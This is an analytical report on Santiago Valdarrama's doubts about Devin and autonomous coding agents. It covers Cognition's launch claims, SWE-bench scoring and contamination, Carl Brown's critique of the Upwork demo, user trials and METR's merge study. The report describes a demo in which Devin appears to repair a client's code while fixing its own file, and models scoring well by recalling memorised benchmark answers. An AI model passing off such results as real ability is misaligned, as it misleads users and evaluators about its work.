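# Santiago Valdarrama's skepticism of Devin and autonomous coding agents

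## What Cognition claimed for Devin, and why many believed it

Santiago Valdarrama is a computer scientist who teaches machine-learning engineering and posts about AI and programming on X, where he has about 437,000 followers as @svpino. He led software projects for companies such as IBM and Dell, according to Real Python's *Santiago Valdarrama*, and he has long argued that AI will not take the software engineer's job. "AI will not replace you. A person using AI will," he wrote in January 2023, in a post archived by the tracking site LunarCrush. That view faced an obvious test on 12 March 2024, when Cognition Labs, a startup with ten employees, introduced Devin as "the first AI software engineer". No post by Valdarrama about Devin itself has come to light, so this report covers his skepticism of autonomous coding agents in general. Devin remains on the market. *Cognition launches Devin Bots,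 a persistent software development agent* (Shao, 2026) describes a new version that can oversee software projects for days or weeks.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model that carries out programming tasks by working in a loop with tools such as a shell (a window for typed commands), a code editor and a web browser. Without the loop, a language model continues the text it is given. GitHub Copilot, the leading coding assistant when Devin appeared, worked that way, suggesting the rest of a function once a programmer had begun it. In an agent, the model's output can be an action, such as running a command or opening a file. The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces the next action.

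Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, walked through an example in *The Making of Devin*, a conference talk in June 2024 (Wu, 2024). That morning he had asked Devin for a website that would help him learn the speakers' faces from a file of their names and photographs. Devin first wrote a plan, which it could change later. It then created a directory, started a project in React (a common toolkit for building web pages), read the file, wrote the code and, after some minutes, put a first version online. The site was a guessing game, and it worked, except that the speaker's name appeared under each photograph and gave away the answer. Wu typed a correction in plain English and also asked for a counter of correct answers. Devin revised the code and deployed the site again.

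A person spotted the mistake in that example, but Devin could also catch some mistakes itself by running the code, which was a large part of what impressed people. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes a case from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. Devin copied a proposed line of code verbatim from the bug report, placing it where the variable it needed did not exist yet. Devin then added the test from the bug report, ran it, got errors, corrected the line, ran the test again and stopped when it passed.

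Wu argued that programming suits agents because each step produces evidence for the next. To fix a bug in a system of several hundred thousand lines, an engineer adds a statement that prints what the program is doing, looks at the logs, narrows the search to a few files and tries something. Nobody, human or machine, fixes such a bug by reading all the code and writing down the answer.

### The claims of 12 March 2024

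*Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) described Devin as "a tireless, skilled teammate" that could build alongside an engineer or finish tasks independently for the engineer to review. In one accompanying video, Devin read a blog post to learn how to run an image-generating model that hides messages in pictures. In others, it built and published a website that simulates the Game of Life, fixed bugs in the code of an open-source programming book, and set up further training for a language model, given only a link to a code repository.

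Cognition's announcement on X added that Devin had "successfully passed practical engineering interviews from leading AI companies" and had completed paid jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. The announcement named none of the companies, so outsiders could not check the interview claim. The Upwork claim was supported by a video in which Devin got a computer-vision model running, sampled its output and compiled a report. ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations* reported that the developer Carl Brown later disputed that Devin had done the job.

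Most of the serious discussion was about Devin's result on the SWE-bench benchmark. Devin had resolved 13.86% of the issues it attempted, while the best earlier system that was not told which files to edit had resolved 1.96%.

### How SWE-bench is built and scored

On the code-hosting site GitHub, an issue is typically a bug report or a feature request. A pull request is a proposed code change that others review before it joins the main code. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected accepted pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the fixes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

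For each task, a system gets the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the codebase from before the fix. The average codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests. The human fixes averaged only 33 lines across one or two files, so much of the difficulty is finding the right place to edit. The system must produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change and how. A scoring program applies the patch and runs the tests. At least one of these failed before the human fix and passed after it, and others (a median of 51) check whether the patch has broken something that used to work. If every test passes, the issue counts as resolved. The resolve rate is the share of issues resolved.

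Another scikit-learn issue required adding the same new option across the library's datasets. Devin added it for several of them but missed two, and scored nothing because there is no partial credit.

Cognition drew 570 of the 2,294 issues at random and gave Devin the issue text and a copy of the project, with all later changes removed from the history so that Devin could not look up the real fix. Devin had 45 minutes per issue and no human input. Before scoring, the team restored the original test files in case Devin had altered them. Devin resolved 79 of the 570 issues, or 13.86%. Of the successful runs, 72% took more than ten minutes, which Cognition interpreted as a sign that repeated attempts were helping. In a separate experiment on 100 issues, the team also let Devin see the tests, and it resolved 23%.

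The earlier results came from models without a loop. Jimenez and colleagues gave each model the issue and a selection of files, and the model wrote its patch in a single attempt. When a keyword-based search chose the files, Anthropic's Claude 2 did best, at 1.96%. When the researchers supplied the files the human fix had edited, Claude 2 reached 4.8%. Devin had to find the files itself but could run code as often as time allowed, so the gap reflects the loop as well as the model.

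SWE-bench was nearly untouched in early 2024, but it is no longer a good test of frontier models. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI advised against using even the 500-issue subset that human reviewers had judged clear and solvable, because benchmark material has increasingly leaked into models' training data.

### The case for believing it

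Cognition looked credible before anyone had used Devin. Its founding team had won ten gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and Founders Fund had led a $21 million investment. Bloomberg's Ashlee Vance wrote that Devin could "take on and finish an entire software project on its own". Slashdot's *Gold-Medalist Coders Build an AI That Can Do Their Job for Them* quotes the opening of his article.

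Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI developments, began with the sensible assumption that Cognition had filmed many attempts for its launch video and published the best. In *On Devin* (2024), he changed his mind, mostly because of people who had used Devin. Patrick Collison, a cofounder of the payments company Stripe, wrote that the demos were not just cherry-picked and that Devin was "very impressive in practice". The developer Mckay Wrigley showed himself working with Devin for half an hour. Alex Atallah, formerly chief technical officer of the digital marketplace OpenSea, wrote that Devin was the first agent he had used that felt like a useful person at the other end, according to LeadDev's *What is Devin and can it really replace developers?* (2024).

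Collison's hands-on experience gave his opinion some weight, since few of the people arguing about Devin that week had used it. But he was hardly neutral. In the launch post, Wu thanked him and his brother John by name for their support.

Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, went further. In a post that Mowshowitz quoted, he called Devin the first demo of any agent that seemed to cross the threshold of human level and work reliably. He argued that a system that can try a plan, look at the results and plan again until it succeeds is fundamentally different from one that answers once. That seems right, but his conclusion about reliability is strange, because a demo cannot establish reliability and Devin's score of 13.86% is hard to reconcile with it.

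Mowshowitz's argument holds up better, because it did not require Devin to be good yet. He said such results did not mean that software engineering was close to being automated. Bindu Reddy, head of Abacus.AI, had dismissed the excitement because automation was "at least 3-5 years away". Mowshowitz agreed with that estimate but replied that three to five years is not very long, especially for someone in their twenties choosing a career. Agents were working better with existing models than he and others had expected, and he thought they would improve again with each stronger model. The field's progress therefore mattered more than the absolute score.

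He mistook 13.8% for the share of Upwork jobs that Devin could do, when the figure refers to GitHub issues. The argument still holds, but the mistake suggests how easily readers confused Cognition's separate claims.

His reading had some independent support. The SWE-bench website records that SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, scored 12.47% in the same month. Two agents scoring above 12% so soon after a best of 1.96% looks more like progress across the field than one company's isolated result. It also makes Devin look less unusual than the launch suggested. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, expected the change to come in stages, as it had in driving, where AI first helped with well-defined tasks. Developing.dev's *How AI Will Affect Your Career* took up that comparison in the week of the launch.

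### The first doubts

Developers other than Valdarrama objected within days. In *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*, an issue of his newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, Gergely Orosz pointed out that Devin had failed on six of every seven issues in the benchmark. He would expect a junior engineer to do at least as well as Devin and a senior engineer to resolve nearly all of the issues. The second expectation is probably too high for this benchmark, because Cognition found a task whose test requires the exact wording of an error message, and no engineer could pass that test from the issue alone.

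Orosz also looked for Devin's work on Cognition's own website and found none. The product seemed to him a "heavily work-in-progress prototype", closer to a coding assistant than to a colleague. By June, Wu could partly answer this criticism. Devin had built a search bar for Cognition's product, along with internal dashboards and connections to other services. But a Cognition engineer had specified the search bar and asked for changes after seeing the first version.

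Copilot already had 1.3 million paying developers, and Orosz reasoned that a startup offering one more assistant would struggle to win them over, so it had little choice but to promise a replacement for the engineer. He pointed out that this promise was an old one. The designers of COBOL, a programming language from 1959, wanted business people to write their own programs, but the result was a demand for COBOL programmers. All of this is a reason to expect exaggeration from Cognition, though it doesn't help much in estimating how large the exaggeration was.

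The people LeadDev quoted worried more about what happens when the agent goes wrong. Eerke Boiten, a professor at De Montfort University, said he was reasoning without any experience of Devin. He expected it to make systematic errors and doubted that it would leave the code in a state a human engineer could recover. Pietro Schirano of EverArt liked the demo, though he thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could do a lot of it on request. He saw value in Devin for developers, who can tell whether the code is correct, but much less for people who have never programmed.

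Mowshowitz was interested in the trend but shared some of this skepticism. He thought that getting code people could maintain, build on and deploy with confidence was a very different matter. He also asked how anyone would dare give such a program command-line access to a computer that held their passwords.

People disagreed about two things. The first was whether a handful of videos and a score on 570 issues were good grounds for believing that Devin could do what Cognition described. The second, which would remain even if the announcement had been entirely accurate, was whether an agent can do engineering work from request to finished result without a human correcting it along the way. In his June talk, Wu called Devin "fully autonomous" but also compared his company's agents to "enthusiastic interns", who try hard, lack knowledge and make mistakes, and whose code a human at Cognition still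 reviewed and merged.

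## What Valdarrama has said about coding agents

Valdarrama has praised AI tools for programming. On 4 January 2023, five weeks after ChatGPT appeared, he gave it more than 200 lines of JavaScript and asked for the same program in Python. He wrote that the result worked flawlessly and had saved him a couple of days. The analytics site SuperX archives that post, along with one from August 2024 in which he asked anyone who didn't use GitHub Copilot to explain why. Copilot is an assistant that leaves the programmer in charge. When it became free that December, he called it probably the biggest news for developers in 2024, the year Devin also appeared.

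The text of most of his other posts on the subject comes from LunarCrush, which masks some numbers and doesn't separate his words from other people's posts that he quotes. The latest of these posts is from 13 February 2026.

### Overselling

On 1 September 2024 Valdarrama wrote that the people who claim you can write code with nothing but AI are all non-developers who don't know good software when they see it. He compared them to someone who plays a racing game on an iPad and calls himself a Formula 1 driver. He was wrong about who believed in coding agents, since Cognition's founders had won medals for programming and some of those who praised Devin after trying it were developers. But his comparison does contain a better argument, which is that someone who can't read code can judge a program only by using it, and many defects don't show up in a few minutes of use.

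On 5 February 2026, Valdarrama dismissed as "bullshit" the stories people were telling about great applications they had built overnight with AI and the money they were making from them. He wrote that he had used the models every day since they were far worse, and that there was "absolutely no chance" that non-developers were getting anything of value to work from a single prompt without significant manual work. His experience gives this claim some weight. But he didn't examine any particular story, and "anything of value" is vague, since even a small tool that saves its maker an hour a week is valuable to that person.

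He was equally scornful of the idea that software engineering is dead. In January 2026 he asked why Anthropic's chief executive kept saying so while the company was still hiring software engineers. That is a fair question for anyone who thinks the profession has already ended, but it is a weak objection to a forecast, because a company that expects to automate a job in two years may still need people to do it now. On 12 February he added that only a fool would expect your mother to build a grocery app with AI whenever she needs one. This seems to me the stronger objection, because even if agents could do all the coding, most people wouldn't want to decide how an app should behave and then keep it running.

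### Why complexity matters

In 2025, Valdarrama's main target became vibe-coding, which means building software by prompting a model and accepting its code after reading little or none of it. In March he reminded his followers that he charged $1,000 an hour to fix the mess it leaves. In August he described meeting a man who had never written a line of code, couldn't tell Python from C++, and challenged him to name something AI couldn't build. Valdarrama tried to explain but couldn't find the right words.

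On 26 November, Valdarrama replied to another user who had told him that anyone who understood architecture and best practices could vibe-code a complex application. Valdarrama, who had been writing software for more than 25 years, said that he understood both, and that you still couldn't vibe-code Salesforce, SAP or any other complex enterprise application.

The next day he explained why, writing that the more complex a program is, the less able you are to vibe-code it. He said that in a complex project, you and the model end up going in circles as working features break, the code bloats, and the solutions become over-engineered. He compared it to entering the Minotaur's labyrinth without Theseus' thread. He said this happens even with popular technologies, which the models have had plenty of training on, and implied that less common ones are worse.

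The mechanism is plausible. Each change to a large program has to respect decisions made throughout the code. A person who hasn't read the code can tell the model that something broke, but not why. The model may then patch the symptom, and the next change has to work around that patch too.

However, the posts of 26 and 27 November make different claims. A single success would refute the claim that nobody can vibe-code Salesforce. Salesforce is also an odd test, since no lone engineer could build it by hand either. The claim about inverse proportion is that agents do worse as complexity rises, which could remain true even if a better model handled far more complexity before going in circles. That makes it much harder to refute, but less useful for predicting what an agent will be able to do in any given year.

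Valdarrama's argument contradicts Devin's launch post, in which Wu wrote that Devin could plan and execute complex engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions. Valdarrama would expect the worst results on such tasks. An autonomous agent gets even less guidance than a vibe-coder's model because nobody tells it what broke, so it has to make up for that with its own testing.

In December 2025, Valdarrama told a man who had vibe-coded a subscription software product that the code was a huge mess. The man looked confused and said, "So?" Valdarrama recounted the conversation in a post that SuperX preserves. He concluded that vibe-coders don't care about code, will never have to deal with it, and are free of something many engineers consider a showstopper. He wrote that there was an important lesson in this.

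I think this was a bigger concession than he made it sound. Messy code is harmful because it leads to problems like bugs, security holes and changes that get harder to make. Someone testing a business idea may reasonably accept all of these for a few months. It is less clear that they will *never* have to deal with the code, particularly if the idea works and customers start to depend on it.

### Tests, review and approval

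Valdarrama recommends ordinary engineering discipline for code that people will depend on. On 29 November 2025 he wrote that code without automated tests is as good as broken. He added that testing was already important when the people writing the code knew what they were doing, and that AI-generated code was now taking over. He told his followers to learn how to test, even if they had to go into debt to do it.

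On 4 February 2026 Valdarrama warned that many people were shipping AI-generated code without looking at it. He said the code often looked fine at a quick glance but could contain a race condition, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. It could also contain a broken contract, where one part of a program no longer behaves as another part expects, or the same logic in several places.

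These are good examples because tests can miss them too. A race condition may cause a failure only once in a thousand runs. Duplicated logic does no harm until someone fixes one copy and forgets the other. So his position requires someone to read the code as well as test it.

It also requires companies to have tests, and Valdarrama thinks most don't. On 31 January he listed what he sees missing at most companies, including automated tests, code review and any plan for undoing a bad release. When people didn't believe him, he replied that he was talking about some of the world's largest corporations. If he is right, this is a considerable problem for agents. Devin could correct its mistake in scikit-learn because the bug report supplied a test. Without one, an agent has to write a test from its own understanding of the task, and a misunderstanding can end up in both the code and the test.

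His clearest statement on autonomy also dates from 4 February, when he wrote that most companies will "laugh you out of the room" if you propose replacing people with an unsupervised AI process. He thought AI with humans was better than AI alone, and that many uses become practical once a person has to approve an agent's action. His example was an agent that researches topics in AI, sends a summary of ideas to Slack, and waits for the user to approve them. His argument is partly about what companies will accept, so it could be true even of an agent that rarely made mistakes, if its buyers didn't yet trust it.

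In January 2026 Valdarrama cited a survey in which 68% of developers said they spent more time debugging AI code than writing new code, and he added that coding assistants increase the amount of insecure and broken code people ship. The survey is weak evidence for that claim, because a developer who has handed nearly all the writing to an agent will spend longer debugging than writing even if the agent's code is excellent.

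### The engineer who uses AI

In January 2023, Valdarrama said that a person using AI will replace you, a claim about competition between workers who use AI and those who don't. The next day he posted a list of ways ChatGPT saved him hours and told programmers they would never outcompete people who used AI effectively.

By February 2026, he was writing that the winners would instead be those who master the fundamental principles of building software. He still said nobody could become a software engineer today without learning about agentic coding, how to evaluate a model's output, and workflows that keep a human involved. He may have shifted his emphasis to fundamentals because AI skills no longer set anyone apart once everyone needs them.

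Valdarrama's claim that people will lose their jobs to a person using AI still allows for many job losses. If one engineer with several agents can do the work of four, the other three may lose their jobs. Whether they do depends on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper, which he doesn't address in his posts on replacement.

On 27 January 2026, Valdarrama wrote that AI companies heavily subsidize the use of their models, and that when the subsidies end, people who have outsourced their thinking won't know how to function. This is a reason to keep one's skills, though it relies on a price forecast for which he gave no figures.

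### What changed in early 2026

Less than four hours after that warning, he replied to a post in which Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents, especially Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" around December 2025 and caused a phase shift in software engineering. Valdarrama's whole reply was "I agree".

Over the next two weeks he described how he had started giving agents goals instead of instructions in his own work. Previously he might have told a model to rewrite a function using a particular data structure. Now he could say that the function was too slow and ask for a faster one that returned the same results. On 5 February he wrote that this didn't always work, but that his success rate was much higher than ever before. He credited the latest version of Anthropic's Opus model.

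The next day he said he had gone from spending about 90% of his coding time writing code and 10% reviewing it to about 20% writing and 80% reviewing. On 12 February he said he mostly wrote specifications, and wrote code by hand mainly when he couldn't describe what he wanted or the model couldn't get it quite right. He had been running four to six agents every day for months, including Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Jules.

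On 3 February he also joked about his own reaction "every time" Claude Code one-shots something he had said was impossible for AI. About a day later he posted that there was absolutely no chance that non-developers were one-shotting anything of value. The two posts are compatible, because as a developer he knows what to ask for and how to check the answer. But if he keeps misjudging what the model can do for him, he should be less certain about what it can do for others.

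Of his earlier views, his demand for review changed least, since reviewing had become most of his job. The rules he recommended on 3 February for Claude Code's instruction file show that he supervised it closely instead of handing over a request and coming back for the finished result. Under these rules, the agent should describe its approach and wait for approval before writing any code, break up a task that touches too many files, and begin a bug fix by writing a test that reproduces the bug. Each time the user corrects it, it should add a new rule to the file.

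His claim about complexity ended up weaker. He didn't withdraw what he had said about Salesforce, and agents can keep improving while still doing worse as complexity grows. But he conceded in his joke that he had misjudged some of the limits, and after November he posted more about what he could now delegate than about going in circles.

Valdarrama also noticed a problem with his own remedy, human review. On 12 February he wrote that he had so many agents running that 90% of the time he couldn't remember which one was working on what, and that he forgot to check those that had finished. "Models aren't the bottleneck anymore," he wrote. "I am." If agents need human review to be safe, a reviewer who has lost track of them is a weak safeguard. He found agentic coding very helpful in his own work but wasn't sure it was a net positive overall.

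### Sponsors and students

Valdarrama earns money from companies that sell AI tools. His profile links to a page for collaborations, and he has disclosed partnerships with several firms, including Trigger.dev, which hosts agents, and Genspark, which sells an AI workspace. His posts often describe a problem and then recommend a product. His warning about unreviewed code led into an announcement from Qodo, which sells code review. On 6 February he said the biggest bottleneck for coding agents was context, the information the model receives, and recommended a tool from Augment Code that supplies it. Six days later he said he was the bottleneck himself and recommended Oz, a system from Warp for managing several agents. He didn't attach a disclosure to every recommendation, so it is hard to tell which ones were paid, though the problems he describes may be real either way.

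Some of the promotion contradicts his skepticism. Twenty-one hours after dismissing the one-shot stories, he posted a thread thanking Genspark for partnering with him. In it, he wrote that Genspark's users could ask for a website in the style of another and get it with "no back-and-forth". He called this "scary good for solo builders and startups". On 8 February, four days after insisting on humans alongside AI, he advertised "a 100% automated QA team" that tests software around the clock.

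It can also be hard to tell which of his posts are promotional. On 9 February he listed things that agentic coding now covers, such as sending emails and tracking analytics, and said that an app builder called Mocha does them natively. Two minutes later he posted nearly the same list without naming Mocha and described it as what excited him about AI in general.

His skepticism about benchmarks is also inconsistent. In January 2026 he reported that MiniMax M2.1, an open-source model, had scored 72.5% on SWE-Multilingual and 88.6% on VIBE-Bench, and wrote that this meant it was really good at real engineering work. Devin's admirers had made a similar leap from its score of 13.86%, and passing a benchmark's tests doesn't rule out the hidden defects he warned about nine days later. He had been just as quick to accept a bad result in July 2023, when he declared in a post on SuperX that GPT-4 was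 objectively worse than before and included a chart of its accuracy on one task, deciding whether a number is prime.

His other business gives him a reason to be skeptical. He sells a course in machine-learning engineering, so he has an interest in engineers remaining necessary. His February 2026 post about mastering fundamentals was an advertisement for the course, and it said that anyone who thought AI would replace engineers shouldn't join. The view that agents are powerful but only skilled people can use them well suits both the course and his promotion of coding tools. It may also be true, and he held a similar view in January 2023. But I would give more weight to the posts that didn't help him sell anything, such as his admission that the vibe-coder's "So?" had caught him off guard.

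## Were the demo and the benchmark score good evidence?

The Upwork job was the easiest of Cognition's launch claims to check, because other people could read the client's posting and open the same code repository. Carl Brown, who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, did both. According to Larson's *The ultimate dev skill is integration testing*, he has been a developer for more than 37 years, including at Amazon, IBM and Sun Microsystems. He uses AI for his own coding. In April 2024 he published a video comparing Cognition's footage with the job it was supposed to show.

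### The Upwork video

The client wanted to run existing computer-vision models from a repository on new images to detect road damage. 80 Level's *“First AI Software Engineer” Creators Are Accused of Lying* reprints the posting, in which he asked for "detailed instructions" for doing this on an EC2 instance, a server rented from Amazon.

Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence and told it to figure out the rest. Devin produced a report but no instructions. The client later made his own video about what Devin got wrong. He had actually struggled to get the right versions of several pieces of software to work together.

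The omission was more Cognition's fault than Devin's, but it still undermines the claim. Working out what a client wants is part of a freelancer's job, and people at Cognition did that part before Devin started and got it wrong.

Brown also found that Devin had written the file whose errors it fixes in the footage. The file wasn't in the client's repository, although the footage makes the fixes look like repairs to that repository. Some of the errors were ones a human programmer would hardly make. The repository came with a page of instructions for running the models, and Brown found that these still worked after a one-line change. Instead of following them, Devin wrote new code, including a clumsy routine for reading a file, which Python's standard library can already do.

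Correcting your own mistakes is useful, and Devin solved the scikit-learn issue in Cognition's technical report that way. But finding a fault in someone else's code is usually harder, and viewers of the demo would have thought Devin was doing that.

Brown took about half an hour to do what the client had asked for. Devin seemed to need more than six hours, according to the summary of his video in The Information's *When Does ‘Fake It Till You Make It’ Just Become ‘Faking It’?* Slowness is the weakest of his objections, because a slow agent is acceptable if it works overnight and nobody has to watch it or spend the morning fixing the result.

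Brown titled his video as the exposure of a lie, but his verdict was more generous. Tangermann's *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks* quotes him calling what Devin had done "kind of impressive". He used the word "lie" for Cognition's statement that viewers could watch Devin get paid for doing work. In the launch post, Wu had written that Cognition tried giving Devin real jobs on Upwork "and it could do those too!" The footage does not show a client accepting or paying for the work. No reply from Cognition to Brown is known.

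Even an accurate video would have been poor evidence of reliability. Suppose an agent succeeds at 13.86% of the jobs it tries, and its makers film 20 independent attempts. The chance that they get at least one success to publish is 1 − 0.8614²⁰, or about 95%. There is no evidence that Cognition made 20 attempts, but the machine-learning engineer Devansh noticed the words "road damage" in the search box on Upwork, which suggests that someone had searched for a particular kind of job. 80 Level points out that companies commonly choose favorable examples for promotional material. A viewer who doesn't know how many jobs Cognition tried therefore can't infer Devin's success rate from the video.

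### What 13.86% could show

The benchmark score was much better evidence than the demo. Cognition published its testing code and Devin's edits, so outsiders could inspect the failures as well as the successes. It also chose the 570 issues at random, so anyone can estimate how far the score might be off by chance.

Devin resolved 79 of the 570 issues, or 13.86%, with a standard error of about 1.45 percentage points. That gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 17%. A system with a true rate of 1.96%, the earlier best, would resolve about 11 issues in such a sample, give or take three or four, so chance does not explain Devin's 79.

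The interval accounts only for chance in which problems were sampled. The comparison with earlier systems is still unfair, since those had no loop. Cognition acknowledged that neither earlier figure was strictly comparable. The chart in its technical report used the higher one, Claude 2's 4.80% with the right files supplied, while the launch post led with the lower one, 1.96%. Devin's score was about three times the first figure and seven times the second.

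It is more informative to compare Devin with another agent, SWE-agent, whose score of 12.47%, published a few weeks later, falls inside Devin's interval. Devin's score was therefore good evidence that agents beat single attempts, but almost no evidence that Devin was better than an open-source agent.

Devin also left 491 issues unresolved, or about 86%. Many of its successful edits changed a single line. One of the failures was in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The task was to correct how four comparison operators treat the floor and ceiling functions, which round numbers down and up. Devin edited the code for a different function and changed only one of the four operators.

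Another weakness, which became very important later, was that the models underlying Devin had learned from these popular projects during training. Cognition noted this and said the same was true of the models Devin was compared with. The team read Devin's successful runs to make sure it hadn't found the real fixes online, but nobody can check what a model remembers that way.

### People who tried the product

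According to Cognition, Devin became generally available on 10 December 2024 at a starting price of $500 a month, so users could now choose the tasks they gave it.

*Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, by Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker, describes how their team at Answer.AI, an independent research lab, spent a month giving Devin real work. Devin succeeded at three of 20 tasks and failed at 14, and the team called the other three inconclusive.

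Devin did well on the first task, copying data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet. It read the documentation for both services and guided its user through the menus for setting up access. The job took about an hour and only a few minutes of human attention. Whitaker then used only his phone to get Devin to build a tracker of planetary positions. The third success was research on how to make a chat bot. Devin's sample code had errors, but the user only wanted the general idea, so the grading was not harsh.

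After that, Devin failed at tasks that looked no harder. It couldn't collect an author's 25 most recent papers from Google Scholar. It made a color theme that appeared to work until the user modified it and found that the colors came from the default theme. It was also asked to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service that doesn't allow that. It spent more than a day trying and invented features Railway doesn't have.

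The team found no pattern that would have let them predict which tasks Devin could do. This hurt them more than the low success rate did, because an agent that can do only 15% of tasks still saves time if you know which ones to give it. Otherwise you also spend hours reading bad code and trying to rescue it on the other 85%. One team member worked through Devin's attempts at a feature for several hours, gave up, and wrote it in about 90 minutes. Whitaker concluded that the tasks Devin could do were so small and well defined that he might as well do them himself.

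The team's table of tasks suggests a pattern. All three successes were new projects or research, and none of the nine tasks on existing code succeeded. But with only three successes, that would happen by chance about one time in seven. At least six of the 14 failures involved FastHTML or nbdev, programming tools that Answer.AI relies on and that are far less common than tools such as Django. That made the trial harder than a typical company's might be, although many companies have unusual tools of their own.

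An engineer at Liquid AI got a similar result after giving Devin ten requests on the company's chat application. *Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024) reports one full success, one partial success and eight failures, at a total cost of $212. The success was the simplest request, a stand-in for a database connection to use in tests. On the failures, several rounds of conversation and correction didn't help, and later changes sometimes undid earlier ones. The engineer found working directly with Claude faster and more accurate.

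These rates, 15% and 10%, are close to 13.86%. This is partly coincidence, because the tasks were different, Devin had changed in nine months, and three successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%. Still, a reader in March 2024 could have predicted December's results much better from the benchmark score than from the phrase "AI software engineer".

### What happened to the benchmark

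Scores on SWE-bench soon rose far above Devin's, mostly on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 original problems to help select the 500 in Verified. Devin's 13.86% came from the original set, so it isn't directly comparable with scores on Verified.

On the Verified set, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored between 23% and 33.2% depending on the scaffold, the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 70.2% with a custom scaffold. These scores come from *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, according to OpenAI.

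Brand and Denain found that a system with such a score could fix mostly small bugs in famous projects. The engineers who reviewed the problems had estimated that 39% would take someone familiar with the code less than 15 minutes, and another 52% less than an hour. They expected only three of the 500 to take more than four hours. Nearly half of the issues came from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and over 80% came from just five projects.

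The time estimates may be too low. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had engineers fix four of the supposed 15-minute problems, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But that is only four problems, and even an 84-minute job is small for the kind of engineer Cognition had advertised.

Brand and Denain thought a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models could fix small and medium issues in Python projects by themselves. They estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty and warned that models had probably seen many of the answers, and both flaws turned out to be serious.

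OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. In 59.4% of them, or about 82, the tests or the description had faults that made the problem extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Some tests required a function to have a particular name that the issue never mentioned. Those 82 problems are about 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to get much above 84%. The leading models were already close to that score.

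Some models had already seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth six percentage points. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. Because unfair tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, a change of a point or two at the top no longer meant much.

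OpenAI had a commercial interest in retiring the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggested that a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are. But as Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* pointed out, OpenAI's own models trailed Google's Gemini 3 on SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended.

The replacement didn't last either. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. If 30% are broken, a model that fails fewer than 20% of the tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. This could happen because some had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass, and a model may sometimes guess an unstated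 requirement correctly.

### Whether anyone would merge the fixes

Code can pass a fair test and still be rejected by a project's maintainers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in the benchmark, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a human or a model had written each one. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude 4.5 Sonnet (late 2025).

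Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human fixes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68%. METR then divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge, and the models' scores fell by 24 percentage points on average.

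Some patches were rejected for style or ignoring the project's conventions, which a company in a hurry might tolerate. Others had more serious faults: they broke other code or didn't solve the issue. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, but METR also told them not to penalize missing tests, which helped the models' results. The result supports Valdarrama's view that somebody has to read AI-written code as well as test it. It also counts against his interpretation of MiniMax's benchmark scores as proof of real engineering ability.

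METR cautioned that the agents had only one attempt each, while a human developer normally gets comments and revises, and that better prompting might have fixed many of the faults. The study is a good reason to discount a benchmark score, but it doesn't show that agents can't write code that maintainers would accept.

### Why the score still mattered

Devin didn't work well, but a skeptic who dismissed its 13.86% for that reason would have underestimated how much agents would improve. In METR's study, which used the same 95 issues and the same scoring for each model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 issues and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a little over a year later, passed them on 63. Leaked answers may account for part of that rise. But the maintainers, who were not checking for a match with the original fix, also approved more of the newer models' work. Their approval seems to have risen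 more slowly than the test scores, although METR considers the evidence for that weak.

The benchmark was also more informative when scores were low. In the interview with Latent Space, Mia Glaese, an OpenAI research executive who helped create the Verified set, said that benchmarks become popular when they measure something important and models get perhaps 20% right, or less. Scores that low leave plenty of room for a better system to show improvement. At high scores, she said, the benchmark was starting to measure whether a model could guess the name of a function. Devin's score was in the low range, where a sevenfold gain was worth noticing even though most of the attempts failed.

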